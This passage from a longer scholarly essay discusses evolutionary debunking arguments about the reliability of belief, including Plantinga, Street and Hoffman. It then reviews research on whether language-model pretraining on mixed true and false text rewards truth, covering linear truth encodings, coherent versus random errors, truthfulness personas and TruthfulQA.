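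Natural selection would distinguish between them in other situations. The racer would walk up to a sleeping leopard to race it, and would let her children join in. To keep her behaviour adaptive, we would have to give her another false belief about sleeping leopards and another about children, each of which exactly cancels the harm done by the first. We can always invent such a set of beliefs, but it is much harder to see how evolution would build a brain that reliably formed them about leopards, rivers and poisonous berries, including ones she had never encountered.

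Merricks concentrates on a later step, from the low probability to the defeater. A claim can be improbable given one thing you know and certain given everything you know, so the low probability doesn't automatically produce a defeater. For example, a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win given only that somebody bought it at a petrol station, but a woman who bought her ticket there and has since banked the prize has no defeater for her belief that she won. A naturalist might likewise say that she has plenty of other evidence that her memory and eyesight work. A defender of Plantinga can answer that nobody has questioned the faculties the lottery winner uses to check her bank balance, while the naturalist has to use her faculties to show that those same faculties are reliable. *Naturalism Defeated*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a volume in which Plantinga and eleven critics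 debated the argument, says that sorting through all the points and replies would take too long.

Plantinga also had a preliminary argument, which concludes that N and E are probably not both true, given that our faculties are in fact reliable. In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober claim to find serious errors in both this argument and the main one. The preliminary argument depends on Bayes' theorem:

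P(N & E | R) = P(R | N & E) × P(N & E) / P(R)

A low P(R | N & E) does not guarantee a low P(N & E | R), which also depends on the prior probability of N & E and on the probability of R if N and E are not both true. With invented figures of 0.2 for P(R | N & E) and 0.9 for the probability of R if N and E are not both true, someone who gives N & E a prior probability of 0.5 should lower it to about 0.18 on learning that R is true. But someone who starts at 0.9 should lower it only to about 0.67, and would still think N & E more likely than not.

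### Beliefs that are useful because they are true

A more direct reply to Plantinga is that selection would favour reliable faculties. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, call an argument of this type a Milvian bridge, after the battle that Constantine supposedly won because his religious beliefs were true. For Wilkins and Griffiths, such an argument must show that the facts about a given subject are connected to the evolutionary success of beliefs about them, closely enough to make it reasonable to act on the beliefs that evolved faculties give us. It doesn't have to show that all of these beliefs are true, since people obviously make mistakes.

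Wilkins and Griffiths think the usual contrast between tracking truth and tracking fitness is confused. Some frogs signal to each other by waving a hind foot, and biologists can ask whether selection favoured this because it is quiet or because it works beside noisy streams. But working in noise is a way of increasing fitness, not an alternative to it. In the same way, they argue, getting things right is how a belief-forming mechanism increases fitness, when it does.

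This shows only that an evolved mechanism could have the function of tracking truth. Wilkins and Griffiths add that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen. Selection would have removed tissue that uses this much oxygen if it did nothing useful, and they find it hard to see what the basic function of cognition could be other than tracking truth.

Those who argue that selection favoured true beliefs also have to explain why people keep committing the same fallacies, which critics take as evidence against their view. Wilkins and Griffiths reply that accuracy takes energy that an animal could otherwise use to produce eggs or repair tissue. A simple rule of thumb that is usually right may therefore be the best way for the animal to track truth with the energy it can spare. Its errors are compatible with selection for true beliefs, just as a fox catching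 a rabbit is compatible with rabbits' legs being for escape.

The reply covers beliefs about things like where the nearest tree is. Humans didn't evolve to do calculus or quantum mechanics, so Wilkins and Griffiths propose an indirect bridge for science. Scientists persuade each other with data and arguments that have to survive the same scrutiny as any other addition to common sense, and people can use their evolved faculties to find those faculties' faults, such as visual illusions. Wilkins and Griffiths find no bridge for religion. The leading accounts of how religious belief evolved don't mention whether it is true, and no serious theologian would compare two religions by how many children their followers have. In their earlier chapter, *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief*, Griffiths and Wilkins (2010) also found that a reply may succeed in one domain and fail in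 another.

Plantinga could object that all this relies on biology, which his opponent has no right to use until she has shown that her faculties are reliable. But if nobody may use a faculty before proving it reliable, a theist can't reason her way to the existence of God either. Wilkins and Griffiths have at least shown that someone who starts by trusting her faculties, and uses them to learn about evolution, need not stop trusting them because of what she learns.

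### Street's dilemma for moral realism

Wilkins and Griffiths deny that natural selection tracked moral truth the way it tracked facts about the environment. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses this difference to argue against realism, the view that some things are good, or are reasons for action, independently of all our evaluative attitudes. On this view, cruelty would be wrong even if nobody would object to it, however long they reflected.

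Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People in most cultures think that their children's survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures who took a danger to their lives as a reason to seek it out would soon have died out. Street thinks that selection acted on simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, which we share with chimpanzees, and that we don't inherit full judgments such as "one ought to return favours". These tendencies then influenced the judgments people made once they had language. If we had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't theirs, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different.

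Street then asks realists how this influence is related to the independent truths about value. If they say there is no relation, they must accept that evolution has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would reach Bermuda only by an extraordinary coincidence.

A realist may answer that evolution doesn't simply dictate our values, because we can reflect on them and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has greatly influenced our values, but denies that it gives us a standard independent of evolution. When we reflect on one value, we test it against our others, and if evolution has distorted them all, the values we use for the test are as unreliable as the one we are testing.

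So realists might say instead that there is a relation, and that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with another, the adaptive link account. A Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect without making any judgment, because ancestral flytraps that did so left more descendants. Street thinks our ancestors' judgment that they should help those who helped them also linked a circumstance to a useful response. It would have had the same effect on their reproduction whether or not there were any independent facts about what they should do. She prefers the adaptive link account because it is clearer, explains more and doesn't assume that such facts exist.

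To explain why a common-sense belief helped our ancestors, we have to assume that it was true, but we don't need that assumption to explain why a moral belief helped them. Believing that there was a leopard in the tree helped an ancestor because the leopard was there. If it hadn't been, she would have missed a meal for no reason. Believing that she ought to feed her baby helped because it got her to feed the baby.

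Street concludes that we should give up realism and keep our values. If what is valuable depends on our evaluative attitudes, there is no independent truth that our evolved attitudes could fail to match. Richard Joyce starts from similar premises and concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified, though he thinks we may have practical reasons to keep using moral language as a fiction. Kahane points out that the argument works only against people who believe in objective values. An opponent of utilitarianism who rejects objective values therefore has no reason to worry about Greene's and Singer's arguments.

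Realists have mostly disputed the causal premise or the need for tracking. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* points out that we couldn't fully explain a competent mathematician's beliefs without mentioning that she recognised good reasons for them. If people sometimes recognise good moral reasons too, an explanation that mentions only selection and culture is incomplete. Street denies that they recognise any such independent reasons, so this reply shows only that her premise isn't neutral. Kahane doubts the premise on less partisan grounds, because values differ so much between cultures that evolution can't straightforwardly explain all of them. If it explains some more than others, we should lower our confidence in each value to match instead of giving up on all of them. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's recent form of realism doesn't need a tracking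 relation, so it avoids Street's version of the dilemma but faces a different one.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Street and Kahane both accept, or at least don't dispute, that selection made our senses fairly accurate about our surroundings. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues dispute this. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues try to prove mathematically that selection generally works against accurate perception.

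They imagine animals that compete for territories or food. An animal can't observe the state of the world directly. It receives sensory signals, each of which could have been caused by several states, and chooses between them. Both strategies use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each state is, given the signal. An animal with the "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state behind each signal and chooses the signal whose most probable state is best for it. An animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy weights the fitness of every possible state behind a signal by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the signal with the highest total.

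In their example there are three foods and two signals.

| Food | Fitness from eating it | How common it is | Chance that it causes signal 1 | Chance that it causes signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 4 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

After signal 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. After signal 2 they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The most probable food is therefore B for signal 1 and C for signal 2, and since B is slightly better than C, the Truth animal chooses signal 1. The expected fitness from each signal is

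signal 1: (1/13 × 20) + (9/13 × 4) + (3/13 × 3) = 5

signal 2: (1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3) = 6.6

The Fitness-only animal chooses signal 2 because it is more likely to be the excellent food A. Over many generations, its descendants should drive the Truth animals to extinction.

The theorem generalises this result. The Fitness-only strategy always picks the signal with the highest expected fitness, so the Truth strategy can at best match it. Prakash and colleagues calculate that if there are n possible sensory signals, and we consider all possible fitness functions and all possible prior probabilities, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

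(n − 3) / (n − 1)

"Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception" compares perception tuned to fitness with perception tuned to truth. Over all possible fitness functions, the probability that the fitness strategy beats the truth strategy is at least a third when an organism has four perceptual signals and at least 98% when it has 101. The paper concludes that perception evolved to guide action by hiding reality. On its "interface theory", objects in space are like the icons on a computer's desktop. A blue icon helps a user open a file, although nothing in the computer's memory is blue.

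The 98% figure depends on two assumptions about how often the two strategies agree on the best signal. The calculation assumes that fitness and probability have no particular relation, and that fitness can vary in any way between neighbouring states. In most environments, water at 20 degrees is about as good for a fish as water at 21. If fitness changes smoothly like this, then the finer an animal's senses are, the closer the fitness of the most probable state is to the average fitness of all the states that might lie behind the signal, and the closer the payoffs of the two strategies should be. In the example, an animal that could tell the three foods apart with certainty would make the same choice under either strategy.

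The names of the strategies are a bigger problem. The Fitness-only animal can't calculate 6.6 without knowing that signal 2 comes from food A one time in five. It uses everything that the Truth animal knows about the world. The Truth animal does worse because it ignores most of this information and acts as if its best guess were certain, not because it cares too much about what is true. The result gives an animal a good reason not to act on a best guess alone, but no reason to prefer inaccurate probabilities.

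Prakash and colleagues might reply that the animal needn't calculate anything, because selection could build in a preference for signal 2 without the animal ever representing the foods. The published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* presents its result as what follows if we assume that perception involves inferring states of the objective world. Its supporters don't accept that assumption, so they can take the theorem as a reason to abandon it.

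But a built-in preference suits only one purpose. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. To lay its eggs, the frog only needs to perceive water as good or bad, so very fresh and very salty pools could look the same to it. But if the frog also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, it will go hungry if it can't tell fresh water from very salty water. A frog that perceives how salty the water is can use the same information for both purposes.

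Berke and colleagues tested this idea with simulated evolution, in which a program selects and recombines artificial perceptual systems over many generations. As they gave the simulated creatures more independent goals, the difference between systems that represented usefulness and systems that represented the world disappeared. The result holds only if perception is inflexible, as human vision largely is. A branch looks the same whether you want firewood or a weapon. If perception could change completely with every new goal, it could represent a different kind of usefulness each time. Hoffman and a colleague had acknowledged in 2012 that animals may have several goals, but they saw no principled reason why this should favour accuracy and left the question open pending modelling.

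Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, also offers counterexamples to Hoffman's argument and concludes that it works only under an extreme assumption. Berke and colleagues say his paper is one of only two before theirs to consider more than one goal. They also mention critics who object to how the theory defines accurate perception, and others who ask how an animal whose perception is only an interface could cope with situations its ancestors never met.

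### Better safe than sorry

Hoffman's opponents still have to address cases in which a mistake seems useful. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls an example by Christopher Peacocke in which a prey animal perceives a predator as 20 feet away when it is 30 feet away. The prey runs sooner than it otherwise would and is more likely to survive.

An animal that saw the distance correctly and ran at 30 feet would survive just as often. To see when it should run, suppose that failing to flee from a real predator costs 100 units of fitness and that fleeing from nothing costs 1. If p is the probability that a predator is present, staying has an expected cost of 100p and fleeing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Fleeing is better when

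100p > 1 − p

which means when p is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose that an animal hears a rustle and correctly judges that there is a 5% chance of a predator. On 100 such occasions there will be about five predators. If it always flees, it will pay for 95 false alarms, at a cost of 95. If it always stays, it will lose 500. It should therefore run every time, although it is right to think that there is almost certainly nothing there.

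An animal with accurate beliefs about predators may still bolt at every rustle, because its behaviour also depends on how much worse it is to be caught than to flee needlessly. That difference alone is enough to explain its caution. Selection can favour fleeing even when 95 of every 100 alarms are false, without distorting any of the animal's beliefs, though an observer might take the behaviour as evidence that the animal was deluded.

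Natural selection could also produce the same behaviour by making the animal certain of a predator whenever it hears a rustle. But the exaggerated belief would affect its other decisions. Suppose moving its young to a new den would lose the animal 10 units, but would avoid a loss of 100 if there were a predator. Moving is worthwhile only if the probability of a predator is above 10%. If the probability is lower but still high enough to justify running, an animal with an accurate belief will run and leave its young where they are, while the certain animal will move them after every rustle. An animal whose only response to predators is to run has less to lose from the exaggeration. It is also less clear that its belief is false, since its inner alarm might mean "possible predator" instead of "predator", and would then usually be correct.

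In a paper on when true beliefs are selectively advantageous, the philosopher Chris Stephens examines the better-safe-than-sorry argument. He holds that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a wide range of circumstances, though not in all of them. Wilkins and Griffiths argue that when evidence is uncertain, an animal can't reduce its risk of missing something real without raising its risk of believing in something unreal. They define the best possible truth-tracking as getting as much relevant truth as one's resources allow, with no more error than one needs to get it.

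This defence shouldn't be used to explain away every error. The same comment mentions a 2019 paper by Adrienne Prettyman on systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help us tell things apart. In a 2009 review, Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that selection might have favoured for their own sake, rather than as side effects of a method that saves effort or errs on the side of caution. According to Wilkins and Griffiths, they found that the most plausible case was people's unrealistically positive views of themselves and their prospects.

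Someone who overestimates her chances of success may try things she would otherwise avoid, and sometimes succeed. But she benefits only if she is right about most other things, such as who her friends are and what they said to her yesterday. Wilkins and Griffiths think that a helpful false belief like hers could only have evolved among creatures that generally tracked the truth. It is therefore hard to debunk belief in general by pointing to a few such errors, because they help us only when most of our other beliefs are true.

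### Being unreliable and not caring

Even if the debunkers are right and evolution has left us with mostly false beliefs about morality, or even about trees, it doesn't follow that we are indifferent to the truth. A surveyor whose steel tape has stretched may measure every field three times and record each result carefully. All her figures will be wrong, and she will have no justification for them once she learns about the tape, but she was still trying to get them right. Street's argument applies fully to a moral philosopher who has spent forty years honestly examining her values. If Street is right, those years brought her no nearer to an independent truth about value, but they are still strong evidence that she cared about it.

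On Frankfurt's account, a speaker who is indifferent to the truth can still be accurate. A press secretary who reads out whatever an honest department gives her will be right nearly all the time, whether or not she cares if it is true.

Some debunking arguments come closer to a charge of indifference, because the off-track process is one of the believer's own motives. The doting mother doesn't let the evidence about her son affect what she thinks of him, and we might reasonably say she cares more about admiring him than about being right. But she believes what she says, which Frankfurt's bullshitter need not do. And in the evolutionary arguments, the off-track process is natural selection, which is not anyone's motive.

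To infer indifference from unreliability, one would have to show that the speaker, like the car dealer, has the truth available or could easily find it, and ignores it. The history of her faculties can't show this by itself. How she responds to a defeater is better evidence. If the surveyor cares about accuracy, she will buy a new tape and measure the fields again when she hears that hers has stretched. If she sends out the old figures because the clients won't check, she has become a bullshitter, even though the tape is no less reliable than before.

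A speaker can respond to evidence in what she says even when the evidence doesn't change how things seem to her. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. If she cares about the truth, she will say that they are equal, even though her visual system doesn't respond to the measurement. So a fault in one part of a speaker is not enough to show that what she says is insensitive to the truth.

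The argument of Hicks and his colleagues needs the same extra step. If they could show that ChatGPT's statements came from an off-track process, a reader who believed those statements without checking them would have an undermining defeater for her beliefs. This would give her a good reason to look things up, but she would have the same reason if the statements came from an honest but badly informed source.

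## What next-word prediction rewards when true and false text are mixed

Whether pretraining is an off-track process depends partly on the corpus. The people who wrote it were often trying to describe the world, but they also made mistakes, passed on rumours and lied. A network is trained to predict all of this writing, so it isn't obvious that the loss rewards separating true statements from false ones.

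### A corpus with two kinds of sequence

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial corpus that lets us calculate the size of that reason. Each training sequence contains two unrelated claims, and each claim pairs a subject with an attribute, such as "capital of France" with "Paris" or "Churchill's nationality" with "British". Every subject has one correct attribute. A program decides at random whether each sequence will be truthful. If it will be, both attributes are correct; otherwise, the program picks both at random from the full list.

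A first claim about France helps show what kind of sequence this is, even though it contains no information about Churchill. If it gives "Oslo" as the capital, the program must be picking at random, so "British" is no likelier than any other attribute to appear in a claim about Churchill that follows.

Suppose that 80% of sequences are truthful and that there are 100 attributes. It is convenient here to measure the loss in bits, using logarithms to base 2, so that a token with a probability of one half costs one bit. Consider a network that has memorised every correct attribute but ignores the difference between the two kinds of sequence. The best it can do for the second attribute is to give the correct one a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/100, or 0.802, and each of the other 99 a probability of 0.002. Its average loss is

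−0.802 log₂ 0.802 − 99 × 0.002 × log₂ 0.002 ≈ 2.03 bits

Now consider a network that has also identified the kind of sequence. In a truthful one it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1, at no loss. In a random one it should spread its probability evenly over all 100 attributes, which costs log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Random sequences come up a fifth of the time, so its average loss is

0.2 × log₂ 100 ≈ 1.33 bits

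Identifying the kind of sequence therefore saves about 0.70 bits. Nearly two thirds of that saving comes from the random sequences, where the network predicts better by giving the true answer a lower probability.

A real network has no label for the kind of sequence and must infer it from the first claim, which works almost as well as having the label. A wrong first attribute proves that the sequence is random. After a right one, the chance that the program picked it at random is only about one in 400. A network that used this evidence perfectly would save 0.68 bits.

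The saving depends on the correlation between the two claims. If the program decided afresh for each claim whether to be truthful, the first would be no guide to the second and the saving would be zero. It also depends on the mixture. With a very long list of attributes, and a proportion ρ of truthful sequences, the saving approaches

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

which is highest, at one bit, when half of the sequences are truthful, and falls towards zero as either kind becomes rare.

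### What the networks learned, and in what order

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, on this corpus. In their main experiments, 99% of the sequences were truthful and there were 512 attributes, so identifying whether a sequence was truthful would save only about 0.08 bits. During training, they repeatedly fitted a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the network's internal activations whether a sequence was truthful.

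The networks memorised the facts first. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, they predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of truthful sequences, and they gave it just as high a probability after a false first claim. The probe could not separate truthful sequences from random ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, when it suddenly became able to. At about the same time, the networks began to give the correct second attribute a lower probability when the first claim was false.

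The order makes sense because a network can't detect a wrong attribute until it has stored the right one. Raising the proportion of truthful sequences delayed the second stage, but it still occurred when 99.9% were truthful. When every sequence was truthful, these networks never developed the distinction.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the simplest networks compute it. The network adds together internal vectors for the first subject and the first attribute. Training shapes these vectors so that a correct pair largely cancels out, while an incorrect pair leaves a remainder. A later step, called normalization, rescales the total to a fixed length. As an invented example, suppose the part of the total that favours the correct second attribute has a length of 3, and a false first claim adds a remainder of length 4 at right angles to it. The total then has a length of 5, so rescaling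 it to 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.6, compared with 1 if there were no remainder, and the network's prediction is less confident.

The network tracks truth only in a limited way. It compares a claim with what it has memorised, and in this corpus the true attribute is the one that usually accompanies the subject. The mechanism may also be peculiar to small networks. Ravfogel and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved at intervals during its training on ordinary text. As in the toy world, the model's memory for facts improved early and a probe's ability to detect false context improved more slowly, but the two stages overlapped and normalization did not seem to be responsible.

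It is also unclear how strongly truth and falsehood cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed 2,913 articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned was certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the events were certainly false, and two of these appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels don't measure the accuracy of the articles, because an honest report that a minister did not resign would still contain an event marked as false.

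A test on Meta's Llama 3 8B gives better, though indirect, evidence. The model completed simple factual sentences that followed either two true sentences or two false ones. The false sentences made the correct completion about four and a half times less probable. Since Llama was trained on ordinary text, this suggests that falsehoods tend to follow falsehoods in its corpus, although a model might also have learned more generally to continue any pattern in its prompt.

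### Errors that agree with each other

The untruthful sequences in the toy world are erratic, but people who are wrong often agree. Suppose that the untruthful fifth of the sequences always gave the same false attribute for each subject, as if copied from a mistaken encyclopedia. A network that had memorised both the true and false encyclopedias and knew which one was in use could predict the second attribute in every sequence perfectly. One that didn't know would lose 0.72 bits, so the loss would reward telling the two encyclopedias apart slightly more than before. For prediction, though, the true encyclopedia would differ from the false one only in being used more often, and with an even split they would not differ at all.

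Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one corpus and coherent in the other, meaning that all incorrect solutions to a given type of problem contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

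The usual way to score such an experiment is to compare the correct solution with one incorrect solution and count how often the network gives the correct one a higher probability. This is misleading when errors can take many forms. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among 12 possible errors, each error gets about 4%. The correct answer is then likelier than any single error, but the errors together are just as likely. Krestnikov therefore calculated the correct answer's share of the combined probability of that answer and every error his program could have produced. A network that merely reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%.

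| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer wins the paired comparison | Random errors: correct answer's share | Coherent errors: correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, only the largest of these networks gave the correct answers more than half of the probability. Small networks scatter probability over answers that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't show that they favored errors. On a related corpus with no false answers, a network with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answers only 64% of the probability, whereas one with 86 million gave them 99.7%. On a second corpus, the largest network again favored the correct answers, giving them 59.4%, and there the advantage appeared in networks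 with 12 million parameters or more.

With coherent errors, no size of network favoured the correct answers. Where their share was slightly below 50%, this was mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct answers' share was 49.3% at the largest size. When 60% of the solutions were false, the networks favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs, rising to 90% when 80% were false.

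Even in the random condition, the loss did not favour truth. Every problem appeared once with each answer, so the loss on those problems is lowest for a network that gives each answer a probability of one half. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 59% has a loss at least 0.02 bits higher per problem, so its preference for the correct answer must come from how it learned. Adjusting the weights to fit one correct solution probably helps with other problems that follow the same rules, whereas fitting a random error helps only with that problem.

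A similar explanation, based on compression, inspired the experiment. An efficient code can store each token in about as many bits as the network's loss on it, so a network with a low loss could be used to compress its corpus. Correct solutions take little space because they all follow from a few rules, while random errors have to be stored one by one. But a coherent false rule takes no more space than a true one. On this view, a network should favour truth only when it gives a shorter description of the data.

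The compression view predicts that false rules should do worse the longer they are. Krestnikov tested this with a false multiplication rule that added a number from a fixed table, which he enlarged from 1 entry to 64. As the table grew, the correct answers' share at 86 million parameters was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so it did not rise with the length of the rule. He also increased the number of competing false rules. Paired comparisons had seemed to show a large effect, but the share did not confirm it, and he withdrew his earlier claim that the preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the errors. He now treats compression as the motivation for his experiments and not as something they measured.

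The first figure in that series is also an exception to Krestnikov's main result. A table with one entry is a single coherent false rule, yet the correct answers' share was above 50% at every size. This rule affected only the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct, but he has no tested explanation for the difference.

Whether the network could predict the error mattered more. In networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, he kept the list of possible errors fixed and changed how he picked from it for the corpus. When he picked at random, the correct answers' share was about 55% to 57%. When a digit in the problem determined the error, so that a network could learn the pattern, the share fell to about 43% to 45%. The correct answer was still more likely than the particular error in the corpus, and the lower share may reflect less confidence in the arithmetic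 rather than a shift towards the false pattern.

Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Networks trained on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs did not favour the originals. This is a less clear case of learning falsehoods, because a community that consistently used "Tokyo" to mean Paris would be saying true things in an unfamiliar vocabulary. The false algebra is more clearly false, because anyone can substitute numbers and find that 2(3 + 1) is 8, not 7. A corpus with such checks would reward a network more for separating the two rules. In a variant of the experiment with chained verification, the paired comparisons moved towards the correct answers, but Krestnikov did not measure their share.

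People usually see the answer a network rates most likely, so it matters a great deal that random errors differ from one another. If half the witnesses to a crash give the correct time and the other half each give a different wrong time, the correct time is easily the most common answer, even though only half the witnesses are right. Krestnikov had the largest networks from his main experiment write out their most likely solutions to 500 problems. Those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with coherent errors got 35.5%, although both were trained on the same proportion of correct solutions.

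### Sorting sources into groups

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier version of the idea that networks sort their sources. They suggested that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement about certain facts, and that a network learns to represent these sources as a group. They call the group a "persona", which here doesn't mean a chatbot's character. No source is reliable about everything, so a network can't learn a general distinction between true and false by copying one of them. It has to connect sources that are right about different subjects, such as vaccines and law.

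The researchers tested the proposal on Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions. A probe given only Alpaca's activations while the model processed a question could predict whether its answer would be truthful, with up to about 70% accuracy. The researchers then trained Alpaca further on true answers to questions about common misconceptions. On unrelated questions of the same kind, the proportion of truthful answers, as judged by people, rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers lowered it to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it, which counts against the idea that Alpaca had only become better at answering questions.

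The improvement may still be partly due to the style of the test. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of its questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. On a different collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so the evidence that falsehood generalises is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

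Joshi and colleagues also built an artificial world of arithmetic in which each operator had two possible meanings. One operator, for example, could turn 3 and 2 into 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). They randomly chose which meaning of each operator to count as true. In one version, some sources nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. When a new source had used the true meanings of three operators, the network predicted that it would also use the true meaning of a fourth. In another version, each source was right about a different set of operators. There, the network predicted a false answer from the most truthful of the new sources, because the most similar source in the training data had been wrong about that operator.

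In the first version, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whichever kind of source the network was imitating. They recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, but they recovered the result of an unrelated operation in fewer than half. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the source.

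In this world, the true readings are true only because the program labeled them true. If we swapped the labels, the same sources could produce the same equations, and the network would learn the same things. It grouped the sources by which ones agreed with each other, which doesn't reveal which group is right. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they made true and false answers equally easy to compute, and that in real text one kind might be simpler than the other.

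Ravfogel and colleagues' synthetic world doesn't have this symmetry, because its untruthful sequences are not consistent with one another. It also has no differences of style, so their results show that a network can learn to separate true claims from false ones without relying on a formal tone. Real-world text probably contains both kinds of clue. Reliable sources write in recognisable ways, and they tend to agree with one another because their claims have to fit the same facts.

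### Imitative falsehoods

Agreement is a poor guide to truth when most people share a mistake. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a superstition, misconception or conspiracy theory. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the model's training text. GPT-3's claim that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis is probably an imitative falsehood, since people often say so. Its wrong answer to 1,241 times 123 is not, since a better fit to the training text would have corrected it.

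The best model the researchers tested, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and instructions that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These figures overstate how often GPT-3 was wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers produced more than half of the questions by trying candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. But they also counted "I don't know" as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

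Larger models were generally less truthful. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is made of glass, and the largest model's was seven years of bad luck. This could mean that the larger models had learned popular errors more thoroughly, or that the form of the questions happened to cause mistakes. To find out, Lin and colleagues turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. The larger models did better on the altered questions, which suggests that the form was not the problem and that larger models had learned both facts and superstitions better.

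According to Joshi and colleagues, a 2022 follow-up by Jason Wei and others found that truthfulness began to rise again beyond a certain model size. This is probably because the corpus contains both the superstition and its debunking, and a more capable network can distinguish the contexts where each appears. Even so, a network that predicts perfectly will continue an old wives' tale with bad luck and an encyclopedia entry with broken glass. A question without context doesn't indicate which kind of text it belongs to, so the answer depends on what usually follows such questions in the corpus, or on what later training has added.

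### What people believe and what is so

One could accept these results and still object that text teaches a network only what people believe. Facts influence a sentence through the writer's beliefs about them, and the loss depends on the sentence. In 1980 nearly all medical writers blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Researchers later found that a bacterium causes many of them. A network trained on text written up to 1980 would usually have had a lower loss by predicting "stress" than "bacteria", and making the network larger would not have changed this.

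The experiments above do little to answer the objection. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts accept, and by that definition the network of 1980 would have counted as truthful about ulcers. Lin and colleagues use a stricter standard, literal truth about the real world, but most of their questions concern matters on which experts are right and popular opinion is wrong, so a network could do well by predicting what experts would say. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world, the true claim is always the one that most sequences make.

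A theorem by Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, makes the objection more precise. They assume that hidden variables, such as a topic or a writer's intention, generate each piece of text, and ask what a network learns by predicting the next token. Their answer is that its internal representation of a text x will be approximately

A × [log p(c | x)] + b

where c stands for the values of the hidden variables, p(c | x) is the probability of each combination of values given the text, and A and b are a fixed matrix and a fixed vector. In other words, the network encodes how probable each hidden explanation of the text is. The result requires ideal training, a network flexible enough to match the true probabilities, and text that almost settles the values of the hidden variables.

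Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that an ideal network recovers the variables that generate real text, but it doesn't specify what those variables are. If they include the state of the world, and not only writers' opinions and styles, then the network recovers something about the world too, to the extent that the text reveals it.

The state of the world clearly helps to predict a good deal of text. Suppose a harbourmaster logs the time of every high tide but believes that the moon has nothing to do with it. Tracking the moon would still predict his next entry better than studying his opinions. Sports results, laboratory readings, accounts and transcripts also depend on what happened and not only on what the writer thinks about it. A corpus from 1980 would have included case reports of patients with ulcers, and some details of those reports may have depended on the bacterium Helicobacter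 pylori even though their authors had never considered it. It is unclear whether the reports contained enough information for a network to detect its influence.

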